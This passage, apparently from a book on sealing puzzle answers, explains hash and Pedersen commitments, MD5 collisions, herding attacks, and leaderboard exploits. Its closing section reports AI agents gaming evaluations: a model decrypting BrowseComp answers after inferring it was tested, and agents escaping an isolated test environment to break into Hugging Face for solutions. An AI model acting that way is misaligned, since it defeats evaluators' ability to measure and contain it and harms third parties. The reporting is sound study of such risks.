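The argument above shows that the archive's commitment is binding if SHA-256 is collision-resistant, but not that it is hiding. Imagine a hash function that works like SHA-256 but also adds the last letter of its input to the end of the result. Any collision in the new function would also be a collision in SHA-256, so the new function is just as resistant to collisions, but it gives away the last letter of every answer. Halevi and Micali warn that joining a random string to the message doesn't solve this problem, because a collision-resistant function may still leak parts of the message. Nobody knows of such a leak in SHA-256, but we have to assume there is none in addition to assuming collision resistance.

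An opponent with unlimited computing power could also count how many nonces lead to c for each possible answer. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 37 per cent of the wrong answers have no 256-bit nonce that leads to c, so the opponent could rule them out. A real solver can't do this, since each count takes 2^256 hashes.

Halevi and Micali's construction assumes only that the hash function resists collisions. The organiser picks a long random string x and publishes its hash, then picks a rule for turning long strings into short ones from a family of universal hash functions. A rule picked at random from such a family sends any two different inputs to results that are independent and evenly spread. For example, the rule can multiply x by a table A of zeros and ones and add a string b, modulo 2. The organiser picks A at random, chooses b so that the result is the message, and publishes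 both. To open the commitment, the organiser releases x, and anyone can check it against the published hash and apply the rule to recover the message.

Since the rule is public, the organiser can change the message only by finding a different x with the same hash, which would be a collision. The solver sees only a short hash of a much longer string, so a huge number of values of x remain possible. A random rule spreads these so evenly over the possible messages that even a solver with unlimited computing power gains only an exponentially small advantage.

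If the answer is long, the organiser can hash it first and commit to the hash. With a 256-bit hash function, x is 1,540 bits long and the whole commitment is about 2,300 bits, nine times the length of the archive's c. The archive's simpler method is probably good enough for a month-long contest, since a solver would have to discover a new weakness in SHA-256 to benefit from the difference.

### Pedersen commitments and the organiser's secret exponent

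The Pedersen commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, uses powers of numbers instead of a hash function. Everyone agrees on two numbers, g and h, and the organiser computes

c = g^m h^r

with the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The numbers g and h come from a set in which the powers of g repeat after q steps, where q is also prime, so exponents matter only modulo q.

A small example uses 83 in place of the large prime, with g = 4 and h = 28. When divided by 83, the powers of 4 leave remainders that repeat every 41 steps, which is enough to give each of the archive's forty photograph numbers a different remainder. To commit to photograph 17 with r = 9, the archive computes 4^17 × 28^9, divides by 83, and publishes the remainder, 81.

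This commitment is perfectly hiding. For each photograph number, exactly one r from 0 to 40 gives 81. The archive picked its r at random, so all forty photographs remain equally likely, even to a solver who tries every value of r.

For the same reason, forty openings exist, and the commitment is binding only if the archive can't find the other thirty-nine. Since h belongs to the same set, it equals g^a for some exponent a, called the discrete logarithm of h to base g. With numbers of the size used in practice, nobody knows a feasible way to find a from g and h. But an organiser who knows a can open the commitment to any answer.

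In the toy example a is 5, because 4^5 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 83. The commitment is therefore 4 raised to the power 17 + 5 × 9 = 62, which is the same as the power 21, since exponents matter only modulo 41. To claim photograph 23, the director needs an r′ for which 23 + 5r′ also leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 41. He finds that 16 works, because 23 + 80 = 103 = 2 × 41 + 21. The openings (17, 9) and (23, 16) both give 81, and both pass the check. For any other message m′ he can use the formula

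r′ = r + (m − m′)/a (modulo q).

Conversely, anyone who has two openings can calculate a as (m − m′)/(r′ − r) modulo q, so cheating is exactly as hard as finding the discrete logarithm. In the example, a is −6/7, which equals 5 modulo 41.

An organiser who picks the exponent a and then publishes g^a as h can open every later commitment to any answer they like, and nobody could detect this from g, h or c. Organisers usually prevent this by deriving h from a public phrase with a hash function, so that nobody can choose a. Solvers should check this derivation before the contest starts. Contests that use SHA-256 avoid the problem because the organiser doesn't choose any part of the function. The Pedersen commitment is more useful when an organiser wants to combine sealed numbers, since multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their messages.

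### Why no scheme is both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding

A perfectly hiding scheme cannot also be perfectly binding. Suppose c is a commitment to a message m in a perfectly hiding scheme. For any other message m′, some random value r′ must also produce c, because otherwise a solver with unlimited computing power who saw c could rule out m′. The check has to accept m′ and r′, since an honest organiser might have committed to m′ in just this way. An organiser with unlimited computing power could therefore find r′ by trying every random value, then open c as m′ instead of m.

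A designer must therefore choose which side gets the stronger guarantee. Pedersen's scheme and Blum's coin toss hide the message perfectly, but the organiser could cheat by solving a hard mathematical problem. Naor's scheme binds even an organiser with unlimited computing power, apart from a tiny chance of failure, but a solver with enough computing power could read the message. The archive's hash commitment gives both sides only computational guarantees. If the archive writes a single fixed line for each photograph, then for any commitment c, each of the thirty-nine wrong photographs has on average about one nonce that would open c to it.

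Brassard and colleagues point out that the two kinds of attack have different deadlines. An organiser who wants to cheat has to solve the hard problem before the opening, because the answer can't be changed afterwards. A solver who wants to read the message can keep a copy of the commitment and work on it for years. This makes little difference if the contest ends with an opening, which makes the answer public anyway. It matters if the organiser wants to keep the answer secret, as Jane Street did with the triggers of models 2 and 3. A perfectly hiding commitment would protect such a secret indefinitely, but its binding would have to withstand every advance in computing until the firm opened it.

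### One string that opens as rock, paper or scissors

A commitment made with a sound hash function can still let the organiser change the answer. *COMpetition*, a solver's account of a puzzle in a security contest, describes a game of rock-paper-scissors against a server. In each round, the player sent a commitment, the server revealed its move, and the player opened the commitment. To win the prize, the player had to win all 100 rounds.

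The server checked openings by computing SHA-256(r1 || message || r2), where the player supplied random values on both sides of the message. It didn't check how long r1 and r2 were. The solver committed to the string `_rock_paper_scissors_0`, which can be divided in three ways:

| Opened as | r1 | Message | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | `_` | `rock` | `_paper_scissors_0` |
| Paper | `_rock_` | `paper` | `_scissors_0` |
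| Scissors | `_rock_paper_` | `scissors` | `_0` |

Every row joins into the same string, so every row has the same hash. The solver waited for the server's move and then chose the row that beat it. The puzzle had a rule against opening a repeated commitment to a different move, but the solver avoided this by changing the number at the end of the string each round.

The earlier proof worked because two different openings always produced two different inputs to the hash function, which was true only because r was exactly 32 bytes long. If the archive accepted nonces of any length, it could commit to a string ending in 17 and open it either as photograph 17 or, by treating the 1 as the last character of the nonce, as photograph 7. This attack doesn't need a collision, because both openings give the hash function the same input.

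Answers with several parts can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose an archive seals a photograph number followed directly by a catalogue object number. The string 112 could then mean photograph 1 and object 12, or photograph 11 and object 2. The organiser can prevent this by giving every part a fixed length, or by labelling the parts and separating them with a character that can't occur inside them. The public needs to know these rules before the contest starts, because an organiser who reveals the format only at the opening can choose whichever one suits them.

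### Twelve election predictions with one hash value

On 30 November 2007, three cryptographers claimed on a web page that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner of the 2008 American presidential election. They said they would keep the prediction secret to avoid influencing voters, but published its hash value, computed with MD5, a widely used function that returns 128 bits. The page, *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2007), also explained that they had made twelve PDF files with the same MD5 value, each naming a different winner. They showed ten of the files, including those for Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey, and kept the other two names back as a puzzle.

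MD5 processes a file in blocks of 64 bytes, updating an internal state with each block. The state after the last block is the hash value. If two files of equal length reach the same state at the same point and are identical after it, they will have the same hash value. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues had shown in 2004 how to produce such a match in MD5, but the two files had to be the same apart from a few random-looking characters. Stevens and colleagues, with Wang's help, developed a method that could take two entirely different beginnings and calculate extra data to make their states match. Cryptographers call this a *chosen-prefix collision*.

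The researchers began with eight files. They merged these into four pairs, the pairs into two groups, and the two groups into one, which took 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 collisions. After the announcement that Al Gore would share the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize, they added four more candidates as a precaution, including Gore. This took four more collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and an ordinary quad-core PC.

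The random-looking data was in a hidden image in each file. In an earlier demonstration, Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks had made two documents with the same MD5 value, but each contained both texts and displayed only one, so anyone who examined the raw data would have found the fraud. Each of the twelve election files, however, contained only one candidate's name. If the cryptographers had shown only the Obama file after the election and destroyed the rest, someone who examined it could not have concluded that eleven other files had the same MD5 value.

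Anyone who knew about MD5's weakness still had reason to distrust the prediction. Stevens and colleagues wrote that nobody should use MD5 to identify documents anymore, and that SHA-1, its successor in many systems, would probably fail eventually. Researchers published a SHA-1 collision in 2017. A contest organiser should therefore use a function like SHA-256, which has no known collisions, and solvers should object before the contest starts if the organiser picks something weaker. Committing to a single line of text is also safer than committing to a PDF, which has many places to hide extra data. Neither precaution stops an organiser from publishing twelve commitments and opening only the one that turns out to be right.

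### Committing first and fitting the message later

The twelve files covered only the winners their makers had thought of. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2005) had already described a way to publish a hash value first and decide on the message after the event. In the paper's example, a man who calls himself Nostradamus places an advertisement in the New York Times in January 2006. He claims to have predicted the closing prices of the S&P 500 shares, and gives an MD5 value. A year later he releases a file whose hash matches the published value. It contains the correct prices, followed by rambling predictions about other things.

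The attack relies on the internal state that functions such as MD5 and SHA-256 carry from one block to the next. Before he publishes anything, Nostradamus prepares a large number (2^d) of internal states and searches for blocks that merge them in pairs. He then merges the results in pairs, and continues until every path leads to one final state. Kelsey and Kohno call this a diamond structure. He publishes the hash value at the end of all the paths.

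When he learns the real prices, he writes them at the start of his file, at a length he fixed in advance, and computes the internal state at that point. He then tries random blocks until one leads from that state to any of his 2^d prepared states, and adds the blocks he already has for the path from there to the published value. The rambling predictions disguise these extra blocks.

For a hash value of n bits, the total cost is roughly

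2^(n/2 + d/2 + 2) + 2^(n − d).

The left-hand term is the work needed to build the diamond, and the right-hand term is the work needed to connect the real message to it, since each random block has a chance of 2^d in 2^n of reaching a prepared state. A larger diamond takes longer to build but is easier to connect to. The two terms are about equal when d is close to n/3, and the total is then about 2^(2n/3).

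The attack is easier than finding a second message for an honest commitment, but harder than finding a single collision:

| What the cheat does | When the cheat must know the final message | Cost for 128 bits | Cost for 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds one collision between two prepared messages | Before publishing the hash | 2^64 | 2^128 |
| Builds a diamond and herds a message to it | After publishing the hash | 2^87 | 2^172 |
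| Finds a second message for an honest commitment | After publishing the hash | 2^128 | 2^256 |

These figures are for a hash function whose only known flaw is its short output. MD5 has other flaws that let attackers find collisions with far less computation, which is why Stevens and colleagues could build a small diamond on a games console. All three attacks are infeasible against SHA-256.

Kelsey and Kohno concluded that if someone can find collisions in a hash function, its values cannot in general prove that a person knew a secret. Nostradamus's file matches the hash he published a year earlier, even though he knew none of the prices then.

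Rules that limit the answer to one short line give some extra protection. Nostradamus needs one block to reach the diamond and d blocks to get through it. For SHA-256 with d = 84, that is 85 blocks, or 5,440 bytes that he can't freely choose, which is too long for a one-line answer. The archive's nonce and answer together take up 81 bytes.

### Why encryption alone may not bind

An organiser might publish the answer in encrypted form and release the key at the end. Encryption hides the answer from people who don't have the key, but it doesn't necessarily stop the organiser from releasing a different key that decrypts the same ciphertext to a different answer.

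The one-time pad is the clearest example of encryption that is perfectly hiding but doesn't bind the organiser at all. It combines the message with a random key of the same length, flipping each bit of the message where the key has a 1. Applying the same key again restores the message. The organiser can make the encrypted text decrypt to any other message of the same length by combining the encrypted text with that message and announcing the result as the key.

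Suppose the archive encrypts the two characters "17", which a computer stores as the bytes 31 37 in hexadecimal notation. With the key 5A C4, the encrypted text is 6B F3. If the archive later announces the key 59 C0, the same text decrypts to 32 33, which are the characters "23". The two keys look equally random, and nobody can show which one the archive used.

Modern ciphers use short keys, so an organiser can't make a given encrypted text decrypt to every possible message. Many also use authenticated encryption, which attaches a tag, a short value that the recipient recomputes with the key to check that nobody has altered the text. A wrong key will normally fail this check, but a cheating organiser who knows two keys can construct the encrypted text so that it passes under either. The tag doesn't prevent this because it was designed to stop outsiders who don't know the key.

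AES-GCM, a widely used authenticated cipher, lets an organiser produce the same tag for the same encrypted text under two different keys. The cipher computes the tag by multiplying each block of encrypted text by a number that depends on the key, adding up the results, and adding a final number that also depends on the key. The organiser can fix every block except one, set the sums for the two keys equal, and solve for the remaining block. A laptop can do this immediately because the equation has only one unknown.

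The organiser also needs both decrypted messages to make sense. AES-GCM encrypts a message by combining it with a stream of bits generated from the key, so the organiser can look for two keys whose streams differ exactly where the two messages differ. If the file only has to begin with "17" under one key and "23" under the other, the first 16 bits of the streams are all that must meet this condition. Trying 256 keys for each message gives 65,536 pairs, and on average one of them will work. The block that makes the tags agree will decrypt to nonsense under both keys, but the organiser can put it at the end of the file, where a document format may ignore it.

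Some forms of encryption bind the organiser to one answer. If a public-key system always decrypts correctly, a text encrypted with a properly generated public key has only one possible message, and the organiser can open it by releasing the message and the random bits used to encrypt it. An organiser who has chosen an ordinary cipher can publish the SHA-256 value of the full random key next to the encrypted file. To announce a different key, the organiser would then need a collision, meaning two keys with the same SHA-256 value, and the original key can decrypt the file to only one message. The organiser can also leave the encryption as it is and publish a separate hash commitment to the answer, as the archive did.

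## How is the answer kept from solvers until the opening?

A published hash value binds the organiser, but without a secret nonce, solvers can test as many guesses against it as they like without the organiser finding out. A nonce prevents this, but solvers then have to wait until the opening to learn whether they were right. Organisers who want solvers to know sooner need another way to limit guessing, and some have chosen poor methods. Solvers have also got answers without guessing, from archives, scoreboards and other people's computers.

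### Guessing attacks and the size of the nonce

Suppose an answer consists of two English words from a list of 20,000, and the organiser publishes its SHA-256 value without a nonce. There are 20,000 × 20,000 = 4 × 10^8 possible answers. A computer making a billion guesses a second, slower than a good graphics card, can try them all in 0.4 seconds.

With a secret 256-bit nonce, the solver has to try each pair of words with each of 2^256 nonces. Knowing more about the answer hardly helps. A solver who has narrowed it down to two possibilities still faces more than 10^77 combinations. The table shows how long the same computer would need to try everything, for nonces of different lengths:

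| Length of nonce | One of forty photographs | Two words from a list of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No nonce | 40 billionths of a second | 0.4 seconds |
| 32 bits | 3 minutes | 54 years |
| 64 bits | 23,000 years | 230 billion years |
| 128 bits | 4 × 10^23 years | 4 × 10^30 years |
| 256 bits | 1.5 × 10^62 years | 1.5 × 10^69 years |

A 64-bit nonce is too short to stop a solver with a million such computers, who could try every nonce with all forty photographs in about nine days. A 128-bit nonce is long enough to defeat any existing machine. Doubling it to 256 bits adds only 16 bytes and leaves a margin against quantum computers, which could in principle search 2^256 possibilities in about 2^128 steps.

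These figures hold only if the nonce is unpredictable. A program that generates it from the time of day in seconds can produce only 86,400 different nonces, no matter how long each one is. A solver who knows how the program works could try every combination of these nonces and the forty photographs in a few milliseconds. The organiser also needs a new nonce for every commitment. If the archive ran a contest every month with the same nonce, the first opening would reveal it, and solvers could find all the later answers by guessing.

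### The hash inside Jane Street's neural network

Before the dormant models, Jane Street set a puzzle in which solvers had to work out what a neural network did, and guessing was part of the solution. It published the complete network, weights included, which returned 0 for almost any text a person typed in. A university student named Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, which meant somebody had designed the network by hand instead of training it. Its last two layers compared a 16-byte number computed by the earlier layers with a fixed one, and returned 1 only if all 16 bytes matched.

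Alex first treated the network as a set of equations. He merged redundant parts to cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000, and later reduced the problem to 20,000 yes-or-no variables, but his programs still couldn't find an input that made the network return 1. He then asked what a puzzle-maker would use to defeat this kind of search. The widths of the layers followed a pattern that repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function. He typed in some text, computed its value with several common hash functions, and found that the network's internal result matched the MD5 value.

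The fixed number was therefore the MD5 value of the answer, and anyone could read it in the file. Alex needed to find an input that produced this value. MD5's known weakness lets an organiser make two files with the same value, as Stevens and colleagues did with their election predictions, but it doesn't help find an input for a value that somebody else has chosen. The network also had a bug that made it compute wrong values for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex spent two days studying the bug, hoping to use it to run the function backwards, and then learned that the organisers had introduced it by accident.

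Guessing eventually worked. The organisers had left small hints that the answer was two lower-case English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most popular words, but at least one of the answer's words wasn't on it. A bigger list produced the answer. Choosing an unusual word does little to prevent guessing, because a solver who doubles the length of the list has only four times as many pairs to try.

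This puzzle would not have worked with a secret nonce, because the network had to recognise the right words when somebody typed them in. The file therefore had to contain everything a solver needed to check a guess.

### Thouless's test of survival

Robert Thouless, a Cambridge psychologist and former president of the Society for Psychical Research, also needed people to be able to check guesses without him. In 1948 he published enciphered messages and kept their keys secret. He planned to try to pass on the keys through a medium after his death. Anyone could then try a medium's words as the key to a published message and see whether they produced readable English.

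Thouless had considered leaving a message or an object in a sealed package. *Data scientist cracks unsolved cipher* (Bean, 2019) explains that somebody would have had to open the package to check an answer, which could happen only once. A cipher, however, remains usable after any number of wrong keys. Stevenson (1968), in *The Combination Lock Test for Survival*, called this a notable improvement on sealed envelopes. According to Stevenson, Thouless told nobody the keys, never wrote them down, and invited mediums to try to obtain them while he was alive. If they all failed and one succeeded after his death, it would be less likely that the medium had read his mind earlier.

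But the test worked only if nobody could find the keys by ordinary means, and a cipher expert broke the first message in two weeks of spare time. Thouless then published another message, enciphered twice with a *Playfair* cipher. To use this cipher, the writer fills a five-by-five grid with a keyword followed by the unused letters of the alphabet, with I and J sharing a square, and splits the message into pairs of letters. Each pair usually marks opposite corners of a rectangle in the grid, and the letters at the other two corners replace it. Thouless enciphered his message with one keyword, added a T at each end, which changed how the letters paired up, and enciphered the result with a second keyword.

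Thouless died in 1984, and the Survival Research Foundation offered $1,000 to anyone who solved the cipher within three years. Nobody did. In 1995 James Gillogly, a computer scientist in California, wrote a program that tried words from an unabridged dictionary. After four hours his laptop found the keywords, BLACK and BEAUTY, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UMGTN CMGVP TLGE RVGB*. The message read, "This is a cipher which will not be read unless I give the keywords."

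The remaining message, of 74 letters, took its key from the text of a book. In 2019 Richard Bean, at the University of Queensland, wrote a program that tried all 37,000 English books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and scored each result by how closely its letter patterns resembled English. After about five days it found the source, Francis Thompson's religious poem *The Hound of Heaven*. The solution was "A number of successful experiments of this kind would give strong evidence for survival".

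In 1948 a large staff would have needed many years to search through 37,000 books. Thouless could hardly have foreseen that volunteers would type the books into computers, but he made the search easier by choosing keys with a meaning. *Black Beauty* is a famous novel, and Bean thought the poem a very appropriate choice for a man of Thouless's beliefs. Two words from a vocabulary of 20,000 also give the same 4 × 10^8 combinations as the earlier example, and the searcher can stop when the decrypted text is readable English.

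The solutions ended the test without a result. Once Gillogly had published the keywords, a medium could have learned them from the news, so producing them would no longer have been evidence of survival after death. Even if a medium had announced BLACK BEAUTY in 1994, sceptics could have suggested that a codebreaker had helped, and Gillogly's success with a laptop shows that the suspicion would have been reasonable. Betty Markwick, who had exposed Soal's altered lists and now spoke for the Society for Psychical Research, said there had always been a danger that a computer would "destroy the test as a test of survival".

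The Society said that 170 formal attempts since Thouless's death had failed, as had 90 others, mostly by mediums. ScienceBlogs (2017) reports that quite a few supposed psychics offered keys and that none was correct. These failures are evidence against the people who claimed to have received the keys. They are weaker evidence against survival, since Thouless might have survived death but forgotten the words or had no way to send them.

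Stevenson, a psychiatrist at the University of Virginia, had proposed a simpler test with a padlock. The owner would set a secret combination of three numbers from 1 to 50 and try to communicate it after death. There are 125,000 combinations, so trying them all at one every ten seconds would take about 350 hours. A computer could list them in far less than a second, but someone would still have to try them on the lock by hand. The padlock is therefore safer than a published cipher with a key of the same length, as long as someone reliable looks after it.

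Stevenson worried that a dead person might not remember six random digits, so he suggested choosing a meaningful word or phrase and converting its letters into numbers. Thouless and the parapsychologist J. G. Pratt wanted instead to pick the numbers at random and then find a phrase to fit them, because friends or mediums might guess a favourite phrase. A key that is easy to remember is usually easier to guess, but random keys can be hard to remember, since a 256-bit nonce has up to 78 decimal digits.

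Later versions of the test face the same problem. In 1990 Arthur Berger, who headed the Survival Research Foundation, began one whose secret key was a single dictionary word, according to ScienceBlogs' *News from the afterlife*. Klaus Schmeh, who reported Bean's solution on ScienceBlogs (2019), has encrypted his own message with AES, a modern cipher. Nobody is likely to break AES itself, but a codebreaker can try phrases as keys, so the message's safety depends on how hard the phrase is to guess. An organiser who doesn't have to rely on memory can write down a random nonce and keep it in a safe for decades. Thouless avoided written records because a sceptic could say that the medium or a helper had read them.

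### Kryptos and the plaintext in the archive

A cipher that nobody can break doesn't keep an answer secret if the answer is also in a public archive. Jim Sanborn's copper sculpture *Kryptos* has stood at the CIA's headquarters in Virginia since 1990. Codebreakers solved three of its four passages in the 1990s, but not the 97-letter fourth passage, known as K4. For decades Sanborn checked proposed solutions himself. He received so many that he began charging $50 for each, according to WBUR (2025).

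In 2025 Sanborn decided to auction the answer. Two writers, Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne, noticed that the auction listing mentioned his coding charts were in the Smithsonian Institution's collection. Byrne went to photograph the papers. Kobek then saw that they included taped-together scraps with the plaintext of K4, as Scientific American's *A Solution to the CIA’s Kryptos Code Is Found after 35 Years* describes. The scraps contained BERLIN CLOCK and EAST NORTHEAST, two clues Sanborn had released earlier. On 3 September the two men emailed him the full text, and he confirmed it. He had included the scraps by mistake years before, while sorting his papers during cancer treatment.

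The Smithsonian closed the files for fifty years at Sanborn's request. The auction house threatened legal action if the finders published the text. They said they had no intention of doing so, and the answer remains secret partly because these two outsiders have kept their word. The discovery also made a correct entry harder to interpret. Elonka Dunin, who helps run one of the largest groups of Kryptos enthusiasts, pointed out that having the text is different from having the method. Before 2025, a person who sent Sanborn the right text had almost certainly broken the cipher. Now they may have read it or heard it from somebody else, so judges need to ask how they got it.

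The investment firm Paradigm bought the archive in November 2025 for $963,000 and took over checking solutions. Paradigm (2026) describes a system meant to keep the answer secret even from the firm. Sanborn typed the plaintext into a new laptop, which computed the text's SHA-256 hash and sent only that hash to a Google service that stores secret keys. The service combined the hash with a key and returned a tag, a short string that nobody can reproduce without the key. Paradigm then wiped the laptop. To check an entry, the system hashes it, has the service compute a tag with the same key, and compares the two tags.

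If Paradigm had published the plain hash instead, solvers could have tested unlimited candidates on their own computers. Guessing all 97 letters blindly would be infeasible, but the two clues reveal 24 of them, and a solver's program can produce thousands of possible readings of the rest. Because the service holds the key, every test goes through Paradigm, which charges $1 per test. At that price, the 4 × 10^8 guesses in the two-word example would cost $400 million.

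The system protects the secret better than it binds the organiser. People outside the firm can't compute the tag, so they have to trust Paradigm to compare their entries with the tag Sanborn made. The laptop didn't hold the only copy of the answer. According to WIRED's *Crypto Guys Bought the Answer to the CIA’s Mysterious Kryptos Sculpture* (2026), Sanborn also gave the firm sealed envelopes containing the plaintext of K4 and of a further puzzle, K5, and its staff say they haven't opened them. That may well be true, but outsiders have to rely on paper seals and the staff's word, as people did with sealed answers before cryptography.

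Paradigm's official rules, issued in June 2026, allow brute force, scripts and AI tools, but forbid entrants to obtain answers through unauthorised access, exploits, misuse of credentials or "other improper means". Paradigm's staff may take part but can't win prizes, and the firm may ask entrants for code or an explanation of their method. K4 carries no cash prize, which makes a leaked answer less tempting. It isn't clear whether "improper means" would cover another find like Kobek and Byrne's, because Byrne photographed papers that the Smithsonian had made available to researchers.

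An organiser can leave similar traces even without an archive. In the photograph contest, a station clock might appear on the retoucher's invoice, or the file of photograph 17 might have a later date than the other thirty-nine. Solvers look for such traces. The man who wrongly claimed to have solved the dormant models had studied an organiser's website, but it only misled him.

### Scoreboards that answer too many questions

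Honest solvers benefit from feedback. Paradigm suggested that AI-assisted attempts on K4 may have failed because solvers couldn't tell whether their tools were improving, so it set ten easier puzzles of the same kind, each with a $1,000 prize. Paradigm's *CTF Challenge*, the short version of the rules, allows unlimited attempts at these, with a public leaderboard that updates immediately. Solvers can use these puzzles to test their tools without learning anything more about K4.

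Feedback on the sealed answer itself is riskier. If the archive replied to every entry with "right" or "wrong", a solver would need at most thirty-nine entries to identify the altered photograph. A score can reveal even more. In a larger contest with 1,000 photographs, about half of them altered, a scoreboard might show the percentage that each entry classified correctly. A solver could submit an entry, change the verdict on one photograph, resubmit it, and learn whether that photograph was altered from whether the score rose or fell by a tenth of a percentage point. After about a thousand such changes, the solver would know the whole answer.

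Avrim Blum, the son of the Blum who tossed coins by telephone, and Moritz Hardt describe a faster way to inflate a score in *The Ladder* (2015). The solver submits random guesses and reverses every entry that scores below 50 per cent. Each entry is then slightly better than chance. The solver combines them by majority vote, photograph by photograph, and the small advantages add up. For k random entries and n photographs, the combined entry gets about this proportion right:

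Φ(0.8 √(k/n))

where Φ is the probability that a value from a standard normal distribution lies below the number in brackets. With 1,000 photographs, 100 random entries give a score of about 60 per cent, and 1,000 give about 79 per cent. The solver hasn't looked at a single photograph and would do no better than chance on new ones. This can also happen to people who mean no harm. A solver who tries many small variations of a method and keeps whichever scores best is partly selecting for luck.

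Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, makes the scoreboard less informative. The organiser computes each new score privately. If it beats the best displayed score by more than a fixed step, the scoreboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the scoreboard still shows the old best. With a step of five percentage points, fewer than one random entry in a thousand would raise a displayed score of 50 per cent, so the solver nearly always gets the same reply and can't tell slightly better guesses from slightly worse ones.

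The displayed score can rise only about ten times between 50 and 100 per cent, which limits how much the solver can learn in total. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the error in the displayed best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of hidden test cases. This holds even if solvers choose each entry after seeing all the earlier replies. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, a cheat gains very little by sending ten times as many entries. However, honest solvers no longer see small improvements that are real.

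Jacob Whitehill showed in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) that scores with many decimal places can reveal several answers at once. In contests scored by log-loss, solvers state a probability for each possible answer, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. The scoreboard shows the average penalty.

In the photograph contest, a solver could give the first three photographs probabilities of 2/3, 4/5 and 16/17 of having been altered, and all the others 1/2. The others then add the same amount to the total penalty whether or not they were altered. The total is higher by log 2 if the first photograph is unaltered, by 2 log 2 if the second is, and by 4 log 2 if the third is. These increases can add up to any whole multiple of log 2 from 0 to 7 log 2, and each sum comes from only one combination. A total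 5 log 2 above the minimum, for example, means that the first and third photographs are unaltered and the second is altered. With 1,000 photographs, a difference of log 2 in the total changes the average by about 0.0007, which is visible on a scoreboard with five decimal places.

Whitehill tried this on the first stage of a cancer-screening contest run by Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions. He reached a displayed log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place among 848 contestants without training a program to read the medical images. He concluded that organisers should judge contestants only on data that the scoreboard never uses.

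A commitment doesn't prevent any of these attacks, because the solver learns the answer from the organiser's replies without needing the hash. When there is only one short answer, it is safest to accept one entry from each solver and say nothing about any entry until the opening.

### AI systems that went looking for the answers

Organisers of AI tests often have to keep the questions, answers and scoring program on networked computers. OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) is a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web. OpenAI encrypted the published answers so that they wouldn't appear as readable text in search results or training data. But the key was also public, because anyone running the test needed it.

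In March 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, that its model had decrypted the test's answers while working on two questions. After long, unsuccessful searches, the model guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and found the encrypted answers and the published key. Some other answers had leaked because researchers had printed them as examples in papers. Neither kind of leak had much effect on the overall score. But the encryption only kept the answers from people and programs that weren't looking for them, and a solver that could search the web and write programs could get past it.

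A far more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and ran them in what it believed was an isolated environment. The agents got out, reached the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an unknown attacker had taken credentials and entered several of its internal computer clusters over a weekend. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible and had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

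Accounts of the motive for the break-in differ. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote more bluntly that the break-in was an attempt to steal the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

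The agents obtained solutions, according to OpenAI, but that alone doesn't show whether they broke in to get the answers or to learn how the scorer works. An organiser should plan for both. Removing the answers from the network would keep agents from stealing them, but an agent trying to learn how the scorer works would still have a reason to attack it.

### Keeping the plaintext offline

The simplest protection is to keep the answer off any machine that solvers might reach. The archive could write its answer and generate the nonce on a computer that has never been online, copy out the 64 characters of the hash for publication, and print the answer and nonce on paper. It should then erase the computer and check that no draft remains in an email or an automatic backup. Before releasing the photographs, it should resave all forty files in one batch, so that photograph 17 doesn't stand out by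 its date or format.

Storing a hash instead of the answer on a connected scoring computer offers limited protection, because the computer also needs the nonce to check entries automatically. An intruder who copies both can test guesses at full speed and find a short answer in less than a second. Paradigm's separate key service is one way to prevent this, as long as the intruder can't send it unlimited queries. If scores aren't needed immediately, the organiser can wait until the solvers have finished and their entries are fixed, then load the answers on a separate machine. If the solvers are AI agents, the organiser also has to shut them down before loading the answers.

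The fewer people who know the answer, the fewer can leak it or come under suspicion when a friend wins. In the photograph contest, only the director and the retoucher need to know. Neither should enter, and the rules should name both. If the archive wants someone else to look after the nonce, it can split the nonce between two keepers. One receives a random string as long as the nonce, and the other receives the nonce combined with that string, as a one-time pad combines a message with a key. Neither string reveals anything by itself, but together they restore the nonce.

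This also means that either keeper can prevent the opening by losing a piece of paper, so the archive should give each keeper two copies to store in different places. If the nonce is gone at the end of the month, the director can still announce that the retoucher changed the clock in photograph 17, but nobody can check the announcement against the published hash.

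## How can the public check the date, the number of commitments and the opening?

Suppose the archive keeps its nonce safe and, on the last day, releases a file that matches the hash on its website. The match doesn't show when the archive computed the hash, because the same file gives the same hash in any year. The director could have waited for the entries, then replaced the original hash with the hash of a new answer. He could also have published several hashes in different places and opened only the one that suited him. A commitment stops him from changing the answer but doesn't force him to reveal it, so he could also open nothing.

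### Posting a hash where the organiser can't edit it

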